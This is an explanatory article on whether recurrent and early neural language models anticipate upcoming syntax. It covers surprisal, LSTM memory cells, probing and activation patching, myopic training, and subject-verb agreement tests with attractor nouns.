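# Anticipation of upcoming syntax in recurrent and early neural language models

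## What does it mean for a language model to anticipate syntax?

A language model is a computer system that assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. Grammar constrains some words long before they appear. In English, a singular subject takes a singular verb however many words separate them, a clause that opens with "although" needs a main clause, and an open bracket needs a closing one. Each of these dependencies is pending until its second half appears. A model anticipates syntax when information it retains from the first half changes its predictions at the second.

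The researchers who first looked for syntactic anticipation inside neural networks mostly studied recurrent networks, which read a text one item at a time. Jeffrey Elman described a simple version in 1990, and Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997. Neural language models in the mid-2010s were usually LSTMs. Transformers, introduced in 2017, then replaced them and are used in today's chatbots.

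### Next-word prediction and surprisal

In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the words "so long and thanks for" might be followed by "all" with a probability of 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08, according to a model. To write text, software draws a word from this distribution, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Most models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and some older ones predict single characters.

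Training uses the same operation. The model reads real text, and at each position the training program computes a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually follows. The model then receives that word as its next input, whatever it predicted. The program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss. The text has no labels for subjects or verbs, so if a trained network tracks them, it does so because tracking them helped it predict the next word somewhere in the training text.

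The same quantity, measured in bits, serves as a research instrument under the name surprisal. Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, write it as

S(xᵢ) = −log₂ p(xᵢ | hᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the word and hᵢ₋₁ is the model's hidden state, the vector of activations it holds just before that word comes in. Suppose that after "The boy near the cars" a model gives "greets" a probability of 0.02 and "greet" 0.005. The surprisals are about 5.6 and 7.6 bits. Both are high, since a great many words could come next. But the gap of 2 bits means that the model rates the singular form four times as likely as the plural, and for questions about grammar the gap is what matters.

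This work borrows surprisal from the study of human reading. *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension* (Levy, 2007) builds on John Hale's 2001 theory that a word's difficulty is proportional to its surprisal in context. Futrell and colleagues treat a language model's surprisal as the equivalent of a human reading time.

### What a recurrent network carries forward

At each word, a simple recurrent network combines two things: a vector for the current word, xₜ, and its own hidden state from the previous step, hₜ₋₁. It multiplies each by a matrix of learned weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a squashing function g:

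hₜ = g(U·hₜ₋₁ + W·xₜ)

Another set of weights turns hₜ into probabilities for the next word. The weights and the size of the state stay the same at every step. The much-studied LSTM in Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, has two layers of 650 units each, whether it has read three words or three hundred. Any information the network uses from an earlier word must fit in this state and remain there through every update in between.

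The hidden state of a simple recurrent network tends to reflect the last few words, as Jurafsky and Martin explain in their chapter on recurrent networks, although in principle it can hold information from the first word. Their example is "The flights the airline was canceling were full". Predicting "was" right after "airline" is easy, but predicting "were" is hard because "flights" is far back and the singular "airline" is nearer. They attribute part of the difficulty to the hidden layer having to supply the current prediction while also carrying forward the information that later predictions will need.

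The LSTM splits those duties. Each unit gets a memory cell, c, alongside its hidden value, h. In the notation of Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, the update is

cₜ = f·cₜ₋₁ + i·g

hₜ = o·tanh(cₜ)

Here g is a candidate value between −1 and 1 that the unit might store, no longer the squashing function. The letters f, i and o are gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. The network computes all four at every word from the current input and the previous hidden state. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell value the unit keeps (despite the name, 1 keeps all of it and 0 erases it). The input gate i sets how much of the candidate is added to the cell. The output gate o sets how much of the stored value passes into the hidden state, which the network uses to make its prediction.

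An imaginary unit in a network processes the words "The boy near the cars". At "boy", the forget gate is 0, the input gate is 1 and the candidate is 0.9, so the cell holds 0.9. Over the next three words, the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, so the cell stays at 0.9 and "cars" does not change it. The output gate is 0 until the network has read "cars" and must predict the verb. The gate then rises to 1, and the unit outputs tanh(0.9), or about 0.72. If the forget gate had been 0.9 at each of those three words, the cell would have fallen to about 0.66. Lakretz and colleagues found units in a trained network that behave roughly this way for verb number.

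Between "boy" and "cars", the hypothetical unit's hidden value, h, is zero, but its cell value is not. A researcher who examined only h at "near" would wrongly conclude that the unit stored nothing.

Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer keeps the vectors it computed at every earlier position, so its store grows with the text. Components called attention heads can read from this store. At the current position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector at each position so far. It converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, then copies in a weighted blend of the information at those positions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe moving information between positions as the main work of attention. At "cars", then, a head could put most of its weight on "boy" and retrieve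 its grammatical number just as the model has to predict the verb. A recurrent network can use the number of "boy" only if that information entered its state and lasted through "near the cars".

### Memory, expectation and plan

Lakretz and colleagues use sentences of the form "The boy near the cars greets the guy". The noun "cars" is an attractor, meaning that it stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. Just after the model has processed "cars", one might claim that it remembers that the subject was singular, that it expects a singular verb, or that it has already chosen the word "greets". These are different claims, and "remembers", "expects" and "has chosen" are psychological terms that must each be translated into something a researcher can measure.

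Memory, the most modest sense of anticipation, means that the model's state differs consistently depending on whether the sentence began with "the boy" or "the boys". The evidence would be a method that reliably recovers the subject's number from the state across many sentences with different nouns. The test sentences have to include attractors, which are later nouns that differ in number from the subject, because otherwise the method might only be detecting the number of the most recent noun.

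Expectation means that earlier words have changed how likely a later word or structure is. The evidence for it is behavioural. One test compares the probabilities of "greets" and "greet" after "The boy near the cars", then changes only "boy" to "boys" and checks that the preference flips. Lakretz and colleagues point out that English plural verb forms are nearly always the more frequent ones, since they double as the infinitive. A network that had lost track of the subject might therefore still favour "greet", which would be correct after "the boys", so the test needs both sentences.

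An expectation can also extend past the next word, but it is then harder to observe. Just after "boy", the model's output predicts only the next word, perhaps "near", and not the verb four words later. Any information the state holds about that verb is lookahead, information about text beyond the next token. To detect it, one has to look inside the network or infer it later from the model's predictions at the verb's position.

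A plan requires much more. In the calculation above, "greets" had a probability of 0.02. A model could put nearly all its probability for verbs on singular ones without selecting a particular verb, since "sees", "ignores" and "greets" would all fit. When software draws the next word at random from the distribution, the final selection also happens outside the network.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model is not necessarily planning even if someone can read "greets" in particular off its state several words early. They imagine a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Its future tokens are easy to predict from its internals, yet the task needs no planning. On their definition, a representation of the later word must cause the model to produce that word and must also shape the words that lead up to it. The sentence about the boy and the cars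 is a poor test of this, since nothing in "near the cars" would have to change to suit "greets" rather than "sees". A phrase like "an accountant" is a better test, because the article has to fit a noun that the model has not yet written.

A plan is clearly different from memory and expectation, but those two are much harder to distinguish, even with better tools, because they can be the same information. In the English present tense, "the subject was singular" and "the verb will be singular" are equivalent. A classifier that decodes one from the model's state also decodes the other, and the researcher chooses which label to use. Futrell and colleagues give an example with whole clauses: "As the doctor studied the textbook, the nurse walked into the office." Representing at "studied" that the current clause is subordinate already means representing that a main clause must follow.

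The training objective also encourages anticipation. A model trained only to predict benefits from keeping information about the past only when that information improves a later prediction. Jurafsky and Martin likewise describe the LSTM as removing information the context no longer needs and adding information that later decisions are likely to need.

Some sentences can help distinguish a record of the subject's number from an expectation about the verb's number. After "The boy near the cars will", the subject is still singular, but the next verb is "greet" whether the subject is singular or plural. If the model stopped storing the number at "will", that would suggest the number was tied to the pending verb. If the model kept storing it, the number would look more like a record of the subject, though the model might still be keeping it for a later word such as "himself".

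### What probes and interventions can show

Behaviour alone will not settle these questions, so researchers examine the model's hidden states. The most common tool is a probe, also called a diagnostic classifier. To build one, researchers run the model on many sentences, record the hidden state at a chosen position, label each state with the property of interest (say, singular or plural subject) and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the state. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the hidden states contain information about that property. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews work showing that hidden states hold a good deal of information that the next-token predictions don't reveal, and probes can find some of it.

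A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. Barez and colleagues note that a state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, relays the concern that a complex probe may itself infer features that the network does not use. As a safeguard, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed training the same probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. If a probe scores 95% on subject number and 90% on random labels, its accuracy mostly reflects its capacity to memorise. A probe's failure is even less informative than its success. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls a failed probe poor evidence of absence, since the information may be present in a form that this kind of probe cannot read.

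Showing that a model uses a piece of information requires intervening on its internal state. A blunt way to do this is ablation, which means switching a component off, usually by setting it to zero, and seeing what the model can no longer do. If zeroing a unit ruins agreement across attractors and harms little else, the model was relying on that unit for agreement. But zero is not always neutral. If a unit's activation is −0.9 for singular subjects and near 0 for plural ones, zeroing it signals a plural subject instead of removing the number information. A component also usually carries several kinds of information, and ablation removes all of them together.

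Activation patching is more precise. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. To apply it to agreement, one would run the model on "The boys near the cars" and save its activations, then run it on "The boy near the cars" with one chosen activation overwritten by the saved one. If the model's preference shifts from "greets" towards "greet", that activation encodes the subject's number and the model uses it to predict the verb. The two sentences differ only in the number of the subject, so the result concerns number and not, say, the presence of a preposition. In a recurrent network, the patch is informative only if it replaces part of the state. The state is all that the network passes forward, so replacing all of it gives the same predictions as running the model on the other sentence.

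The direction of the patch also matters. Copying a piece of the singular run into the plural run tests whether that piece is sufficient to bring back "greets", while copying from plural to singular tests whether the singular piece was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the answers can differ. If two units both hold the number and either is enough, replacing one in the singular run changes nothing, although both matter. If the verb depends on the two together, restoring only one in the plural run doesn't bring back "greets". In some transformers, backup components take over when the usual one fails. An unchanged output is therefore weak evidence that a component is unused, much as a failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing.

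Successfully patching number helps connect memory to expectation, because it shows that the information the state retains about "boy" is what raises the probability of a singular verb. It does not settle which singular verb will come.

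## Why would training on the next word produce information about later words?

After a model reads "The boy", its training loss at that position depends only on the next word, perhaps "near", and not on the verb four words away. The model could therefore discard the grammatical number of "boy" without increasing its loss until it had to predict the verb. Experiments with artificial languages small enough to control completely showed that recurrent networks often keep this information.

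### Elman's networks

*Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) trained simple recurrent networks to predict the next item in a sequence. After each step, the network copied its hidden state into "context units" for use at the next step. One sequence consisted of the syllables "ba", "dii" and "guuu" in random order. The network read one letter at a time, each coded as six bits for features of a speech sound.

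The trained network predicted the vowels well and the consonants badly, because the consonants were random. After "guuu", it could not predict which consonant would follow, but its error on the bit that marked a letter as a consonant stayed low, so it did predict that some consonant would come. The current input was the same for all three "u"s, and a consonant followed only the third, so the network's state must have distinguished the third "u" from the first two.

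A year later, Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, moved to sentences such as "boys who mary chases feed cats", generated by an artificial grammar of about two dozen words. Verbs had to agree with their subjects, some verbs required a direct object while others could not take one, and relative clauses could contain further relative clauses. The input code gave each word its own bit, so it did not mark words as nouns or plurals. The network had 70 hidden units. It failed when Elman trained it on the full mixture from the start, but succeeded when he began with only simple sentences and then raised the share with relative clauses to 25, 50 and finally 75%.

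After "boys who mary chases", the trained network predicted a main verb that agreed with "boys", although "mary" is nearer and singular. (Elman's text calls the predicted verb "singular", evidently a slip, since it also says the verb agrees with the first noun.) The network also predicted a verb rather than a noun. In a simple sentence "chases" always needs an object right after it, but here "boys" already fills that role. Even one word earlier, after "boys who mary", the network favoured verbs that require an object.

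Elman analyzed the network's hidden states using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Two of the test sentences were "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy". The hidden states for these sentences separated along the second component at the first noun, stayed apart through the identical words "who boys chase", and came together after the main verb.

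The timing of that convergence suggests that the number was tied to the pending verb, since no word after the verb depends on the number in this grammar. But the evidence is thin, because the plot shows only one direction out of 70, so the number may have persisted in another, and Elman did not intervene on the state to check whether the network used this direction.

As the network processed "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", its hidden state followed roughly the same path in each relative clause but in a different region of the state space, so it also encoded how deep the clause was. This encoding degraded after about three levels. Elman noticed that the network didn't need the depth information for this sentence, because the correct predictions are the same in both relative clauses. So a recurrent state can contain information about the past that doesn't help with any prediction.

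### When an early symbol survives

In *Graded State Machines*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991) tested how far such traces can be relied on. Their simplest case has two sequences, PSSSP and TSSST. The last letter repeats the first, and the letters in between are the same in both sequences. At the final S, the network can predict the last letter correctly only if its state still depends on the first.

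Even an untrained network carries a trace of the first letter forward, because P and T produce different states and each state is computed partly from the one before. Repetition is one thing that weakens this trace. When a network receives the same input many times in a row, it drifts towards a stable state that no longer depends on where it started. With random weights, networks with 3 hidden units settled after about 3 repetitions, and networks with 15 units after about 8.

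Training itself can also make the network lose information about the first letter. In both sequences, the correct prediction after that letter is S, then S again, then S again. Because similar outputs favour similar hidden states, learning these middle predictions makes the hidden states for the two sequences more alike, and the network loses the difference it needs at the end. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues call this a "homogenizing" process. A network with 15 hidden units did eventually solve the problem, after about 10,000 passes and a long plateau. Adding hidden units helped, but training time grew exponentially with the number of letters in between.

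A second experiment was closer to language. Each string began with T or P, continued with varied letters generated by a small grammar, and ended with the letter it had begun with. In the symmetrical version, the middle had the same statistics after T as after P. After 900,000 training strings, the network clearly predicted the right final letter in 75% of test strings and the wrong one in 6.3%, and made no clear prediction in the rest. It did worse as the middle grew longer.

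Servan-Schreiber and colleagues then changed only some odds. In the asymmetrical version, one transition in the middle became likelier after an initial T, and a different one became likelier after an initial P. A network trained on these strings predicted the final letter correctly every time. The test strings came from the symmetrical grammar, so the network could not have worked out the first letter from the middle. It had to have kept the letter itself. (The asymmetrical training strings were also slightly shorter, averaging 5.8 letters against 6.5, which may have helped a little.)

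Information about the first letter now improved some of the intermediate predictions. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues argue that natural language is usually like this. In "The dog that chased the cat is very playful", the grammatical number of "dog" matters for "is", but it also slightly affects which words are likely inside the relative clause, because one dog and a pack of dogs tend to chase different things. The dependence is stronger in the present tense, because the embedded verb must agree with "dog" or "dogs" as "chases" or "chase".

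### How a later error reaches an earlier state

Whether these early networks retained information depended heavily on whether it helped with the predictions in between, partly because of how the networks learned. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues describe Elman's learning procedure as "completely local in time". After each letter, the training program treated the copied context as a fixed input and adjusted the weights to improve the current prediction, ignoring how the same weights had helped produce that context. An error at the last letter could therefore train the network to use any remaining trace of the first letter, but it could not directly train the earlier steps to preserve one.

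Later recurrent language models generally learn by backpropagation through time, which does let the error reach back. Suppose that after "The boy near the cars" a model gives "greets" too low a probability. The training program works out how a small change to each number in the state at "cars" would have changed the loss. But that state was itself a function of the state at "the", so the program can also work out which changes to the earlier state would have helped. It repeats this for "near" and then for "boy". For a loss L at position T and a hidden state at an earlier position t, the chain rule gives

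∂L_T/∂h_t = ∂L_T/∂h_T · ∂h_T/∂h_{T−1} · … · ∂h_{t+1}/∂h_t

The result is a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights. Here it favours weights that record in the state that "boy" is singular and preserve that information through "near the cars". The full gradient on the state at "boy" is the sum of contributions from the loss at that position and at every later one. So although each loss measures only the prediction of the next word, training shapes the state at "boy" to help predict both "near" and "greets".

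The product in the formula also shows why long dependencies are hard to learn. If every link halves the signal, 20 links reduce it to about a millionth. In an LSTM, each step back along a unit's memory cell multiplies the signal by roughly the value of the forget gate, so with a gate at 0.95, about 36% would remain after 20 steps. Training programs usually stop the backward pass after a fixed number of steps, but what a network learns within that window can also work over longer distances, as it did in a quotation-tracking cell that Karpathy and colleagues found.

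### What an ideal predictor has to keep apart

Training can therefore favour information about later words, and there is also an argument that a perfect recurrent predictor needs it. Suppose that a network reaches exactly the same state after two different pasts. It will then give the same predictions for any continuation, because its predictions depend only on that state and the words that follow. If the two pasts call for different predictions at any later point, the network must get at least one of them wrong. A network with the lowest possible loss must therefore distinguish any two pasts that differ in their possible futures, even if the very next word has the same probabilities after both. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, take this result from a 2001 paper by Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield.

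One of their examples is a process that endlessly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point and sees "01" can be sure that a random bit comes next. After "10", the reader can't tell whether a 0 or a 1 is due, because the 0 might have been either the random bit or the fixed one. In both cases, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it turns out to be 0, the bit after "010" must be 0, while the bit after "100" must be 1. A predictor that had merged "01" and "10" because they give the same next-bit odds couldn't tell which of these bits to predict.

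What the reader should retain is a belief state, a probability for each hidden state that the process might be in. After "01" all of the probability is on "random bit next", and after "10" it is split evenly between "0 next" and "1 next". If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, the belief after a new token x is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾𝟏)

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process emits x while moving from one hidden state to another. Multiplying by the column of ones, 𝟏, adds up the entries so that the new belief can be normalized to sum to one. A belief state depends only on the past but determines the probability of every possible future, so an ideal predictor uses the same state to remember the past and to predict the future.

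Shai and colleagues tested whether trained networks contain such beliefs. They trained small transformers on sequences from known processes, calculated the correct belief after every input, and fitted a linear regression from the model's activations to the beliefs. For a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states, the correct beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The regression recovered that fractal from the activations, even on held-out inputs, but failed when the researchers shuffled the beliefs across inputs.

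In Mess3, beliefs about the future and beliefs about the next token largely go together, but a second process separates them. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ, the same kind of stream that Elman gave a recurrent network in 1990. This process has 36 distinct belief states, many of which predict the next bit equally well. If the transformer represented only its next prediction, those states should have coincided. Instead, distances between its representations tracked distances between the correct beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-bit predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The regression found this geometry only when it used the activations from all layers together, not the final layer alone, which makes sense if the last layer discards information that isn't needed to predict the next bit.

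Shai and colleagues got these results by probing, and did not test whether the transformers use the beliefs or how they update them. The processes were also small, with only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, the full belief state would be far too large to fit in a model's activations, so a language model could hold at most a compressed version.

The theoretical argument is stronger for recurrent networks than for transformers, since a transformer can go back to earlier positions instead of carrying everything forward. Shai and colleagues mention a 2024 test by Keenan Pepper that found the belief geometry in recurrent networks too. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports results for four-layer LSTMs and plain recurrent networks trained on four processes, including Mess3. In both kinds of network,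 a linear map from the activations recovered the predicted geometry for all four processes. The plain networks had no gates, so gating isn't necessary for this, at least on small problems. These results don't show that a network trained on English reaches the ideal, and the network that scored 75% on the symmetrical grammar had not reached it.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

In a transformer, too, a later loss can influence earlier computation. When an attention head at "cars" attends to "boy", the gradient from the loss on "greets" flows back through that head into the state at "boy". But finding information about "greets" at "boy" doesn't show that this gradient caused it to be there, since the information might be present only because it helps predict the next word.

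*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) named two possibilities. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position that is irrelevant there but useful later. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that help most with the current prediction also happen to help with later ones, so the model produces them without any training pressure to prepare for later words. Subject number could well be a breadcrumb, because the word after "The boy" may be a verb, in which case number matters immediately.

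To tell the two apart, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" transformers. A myopic model can still read earlier positions through attention, but the training program blocks the gradient that would run from a later loss into earlier hidden states. Any feature that such a model computes must therefore have been learned for the sake of a current prediction. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, which Wu and colleagues call the myopia gap, then measures how much pre-caching is worth. (Elman's procedure was close to myopic training for a recurrent network, since no error reached back beyond the current step. Seen this way, the asymmetrical grammar helped because it turned the first letter into a breadcrumb.)

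They first built a task that ought to require pre-caching. At each position n, the model reads a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. It must output

yₙ = zₙ · Σᵢ₌₁¹⁰ sin(10·xₙ₋ᵢ) + (1 − zₙ) · xₙ

The model only has to repeat the current number when the switch is off, but when the switch is on, it needs the sum of the sines of the previous ten numbers. Computing all ten sines at once in a single layer is hard. It is easier to compute one at each position and store it for later, although the sine of the current number doesn't help with the current output.

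Ordinary two-layer transformers solved the task, but myopic ones did not. With p at 0.3, the normalised loss was 0.003 for the ordinary model and 1.03 for the myopic one, compared with 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. Linear probes recovered the sine of the current number from the ordinary model's first layer. Wu and colleagues had chosen the task so that a linear probe could not compute the sine itself. The ordinary model pre-cached even with p at 0.01, when there is about a 90% chance that a given sine will not be used in any later output. Its loss was 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic model.

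The result was different for natural language. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28, the myopic one 3.40, and a third model, which could not read earlier positions at all, 5.33. The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the benefit that the ordinary model got from context, even though its training did not reward preparing for later positions.

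They also measured how much worse the ordinary model predicts the next word because its states also help predict later ones. They froze that model and trained a second one only to make the current prediction, using the frozen model's states at past positions. The second model's loss was 3.26, just 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. For a model of this size, then, helping to predict later words hardly interferes with predicting the next one.

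Wu and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of open transformers, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the myopia gap widened with size from 70 million parameters upwards. This result is harder to interpret than the one for GPT-2 because the Pythia models had already had ordinary training before myopic training began. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how much a larger model loses when myopic training disrupts what it has already learned. The sequences were also only 64 tokens long, which left little room for the models to prepare for words much further ahead.

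A small myopia gap has different implications for transformers and recurrent networks. If a transformer computes the number of "boy" to help predict the next word, an attention head can still retrieve it when the model has to predict the verb. A recurrent network would also have to keep the number in its hidden state through "near" and "the", where it does little to help predict the next word. Breadcrumbs might therefore be enough for subject-verb agreement in a transformer, but an LSTM probably needs the gradient from the verb.

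*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) complicates the choice between the two hypotheses by considering another source of features that don't help with the next token, which it calls circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it helps at some positions can also appear at others where it is useless. Myopic training does not remove such features. To remove them, the paper gives the model one set of weights up to a chosen position and another set after it. Recurrent networks also reuse their weights at every step, so an apparently forward-looking feature in an LSTM could have the same origin.

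*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) instead changes the architecture so that gradients from the present loss and from future losses act on largely separate streams of activations. The stream shaped by future losses became a lasting state that the model relied on when it ran. This is more direct evidence that later losses can create a state the model uses, but it comes from a transformer designed to separate the two streams.

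How far ahead the information reaches seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed models' internal computation into discrete codes and measured how much information the codes shared with later tokens. On text from an artificial grammar, the shared information declined steadily over the next few tokens. On a path-finding task, where a good first step depends on the rest of the route, it stayed high for tokens much further ahead. The paper describes these codes as plans, but shared information is evidence only of lookahead.

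## Do recurrent models expect the right verb number?

Elman's network learned agreement from an artificial grammar of about two dozen words. In ordinary text, most verbs are close to their subjects, so a network can usually get the verb's number right without storing anything for long. To find out whether LSTMs learn more than such shortcuts, researchers needed sentences in which the shortcuts fail.

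The standard test compares the probabilities a model gives to "greets" and "greet" after "The boy near the cars", and repeats this over many sentences and verbs. The model passes if the correct form is more probable, by any margin, so random guessing passes half the time. A model that copied the number of the most recent noun would fail whenever that noun was an attractor.

### Agreement in Wikipedia sentences

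In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) applied the test to natural text. They collected about 1.35 million sentences from the English Wikipedia and kept 90% for testing, so that rare constructions would appear often enough to measure. They trained small LSTMs, with 50 units, on four different tasks.

A network trained to predict "singular" or "plural" from the words before the verb made errors on 0.83% of the test sentences. A network that also received the verb and had to choose its form did marginally better, at 0.8%. Another was trained to classify whole sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, after the researchers had flipped the verb's number in half of them, and had an error rate of 2.5%. An ordinary language model, trained only to predict the next word, gave the wrong verb form a higher probability than the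 right one in 6.78% of the sentences.

Most of the sentences were easy, which makes all of these figures look good. A network that was trained directly to predict verb number, and saw only the common nouns of each sentence, had an error rate of 4.2%, lower than the language model's.

The networks differed much more clearly on sentences with attractors. With four attractors between subject and verb, the network trained directly on number was wrong 17.6% of the time. The language model was wrong 32.6% of the time with just one attractor, and with more it did worse than chance, which means that the attractors biased it towards the wrong form. Always choosing the singular would have been wrong only 32% of the time.

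Linzen and colleagues also tested a much larger language model from Google, with two layers of 8,192 units and a billion words of training text, to see whether their own was too small. Its error rate was 28.5% with one attractor and, according to *Using Deep Neural Networks to Learn Syntactic Agreement* (2017), about 45% with four. Linzen and colleagues concluded that an LSTM can learn agreement if the training targets it, but that training it to predict the next word is not enough.

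### Better-trained language models

That conclusion stood for about two years, until Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) published *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*. They trained new language models on the same Wikipedia sentences, but chose the training settings more carefully and tried larger networks. The table shows the percentage of errors by number of attractors. Kuncoro and colleagues estimated the rounded figures in the first row from a chart.

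| Language model | 1 attractor | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linzen and colleagues, 50 units | 32.6 | about 50 | about 65 | about 70 |
| Kuncoro and colleagues, 50 units | 8.0 | 15.7 | 26.1 | 34.7 |
| Same, 150 units | 4.5 | 9.0 | 14.3 | 17.6 |
| Same, 350 units | 3.0 | 5.7 | 9.7 | 13.8 |
| Same, reading characters | 5.5 | 11.8 | 20.4 | 27.8 |

Better training alone cut a 50-unit model's errors on sentences with one attractor by three quarters. A 350-unit model trained only to predict words did better on sentences with four attractors than the small network that Linzen and colleagues had trained directly to predict verb number. The character-level model had 1,800 units, but it had to retain the subject's number over many more steps because it processed one letter at a time.

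Kuncoro and colleagues also reran the Google model. Its error rate with one attractor was 8.0%, down from 28.5% in the earlier test, and its error rate with four was 20.0%. Both teams had sampled 500 sentences for each number of attractors, so chance can't explain the drop, and the paper gives no explanation. Some of the earlier pessimism may have come from the way the model was run.

The problem had been easy to miss. In this dataset, 94.7% of the test sentences have no attractor and 0.05% have four. Going from 50 units to 150 halved the errors on sentences with four attractors but, according to Kuncoro and colleagues, changed perplexity (a standard measure of how well a model predicts text overall) by only about 10%.

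### Nonsense sentences in four languages

A model could also get the Wikipedia sentences right without tracking the subject. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it could choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, removed this kind of help by replacing each noun, verb, adjective and adverb in real sentences from grammatically annotated collections with a random word of the same grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The model had to prefer "finds" to "find", to match "stays".

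They trained LSTMs on about 90 million words of Wikipedia in each of four languages: English, Italian, Hebrew and Russian. *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021) points out that they chose the models that predicted text best and did not tune them for agreement. Accuracy ranged from 81% in English to 96% in Russian on the original sentences, and from 74% to 89% on the nonsense versions. Always choosing the more frequent form would have scored 42.5% on the English nonsense sentences. On the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues, the English model came close to the accuracy of the network those researchers had trained directly on the task.

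The English result is weaker than the averages suggest. The test had only 41 original English sentences, of two types. When a clause separated the subject from its verb, accuracy fell from 89.6% on real sentences to 68.7% on nonsense, so meaning had been helping a good deal. On the other type, two verbs joined by "and" or "or", accuracy rose on nonsense because the real sentences included ambiguous ones such as "if you have any questions or need". This rise partly offsets the fall in the average. In Italian, accuracy with a clause between subject and verb was 93.3% on real sentences and 92.5% on nonsense, so meaning hardly mattered. Gulordava and colleagues suspect that English gives a model less reason to track syntax because its words have fewer grammatical endings and many can be either noun or verb.

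The distances were also modest, averaging 3.6 to 4.5 words depending on the language. An LSTM limited to five words at a time scored 85.7% on Russian nonsense sentences, against 88.8% for the full model. In English the gap was much larger, 58.2% against 74.1%, which shows that the full model used words from further back.

For Italian, Gulordava and colleagues gave the same sentences to native speakers, who chose between the two forms. People scored 94.5% on the original sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense ones, while the LSTM scored 92.1% and 85.5%. People also tended to do better on sentences where the model was more confident. Some of the shared errors were reasonable readings of the words, even though they didn't fit the intended structure. For example, in an Italian phrase meaning "orchard of rules truly pedestrian", both people and the model matched "pedestrian" to "rules".

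Among the 68 versions of the LSTM in each language, those that predicted text better also did better on agreement, with absolute correlations between 0.55 and 0.78. This fits the argument that tracking the subject is worth learning because it improves prediction.

### Constructed sentences

Natural text rarely contains the hardest agreement cases, and never in balanced numbers. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, used templates to build about 350,000 sentence pairs with every combination of singular and plural nouns. Their LSTM had the same size, settings and training text as Gulordava and colleagues' English models, and it did far worse than people on several constructions.

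| Example | LSTM accuracy | People |
|---|---|---|
| The author *laughs* | 94% | 96% |
| The bankers knew the officer *smiles* | 99% | 93% |
| The manager writes in a journal every day and *likes* … | 61% | 82% |
| The farmer near the parents *smiles* | 57% | 85% |
| The officers that love the skater *smile* | 56% | 88% |
| The farmer that the parents love *swims* | 50% | 85% |
| The farmer that the parents *love* swims | 84% | 78% |

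The LSTM's accuracy for "swims" averaged 50% but varied with the number of the two nouns. It was right 83% of the time when both were singular, but only 18% when the first was plural and the second singular, as in "The authors that the minister likes laugh". With two plural nouns it scored 50%, even though both nouns matched the correct verb form, so a general preference for singular verbs was adding to the influence of the nearer noun. Accuracy also depended on the verb. In simple sentences it was 100% for "is" and "are" but 60% for "swims", which would be odd if the network had one abstract rule for all verbs.

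These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Marvin and Linzen compared the probabilities of whole sentences. They report that the LSTM typically gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, even in sentences with a clause like "that the parents love". The sentence scores may therefore understate how often the LSTM expected the right verb form. Training also affected the scores on this test. Marvin and Linzen's LSTM averaged 71% over all ten agreement constructions, but another LSTM, in *Scalable Syntax-Aware Language Models Using Knowledge Distillation* (2019), averaged 87%, about the same as people, who averaged 86%.

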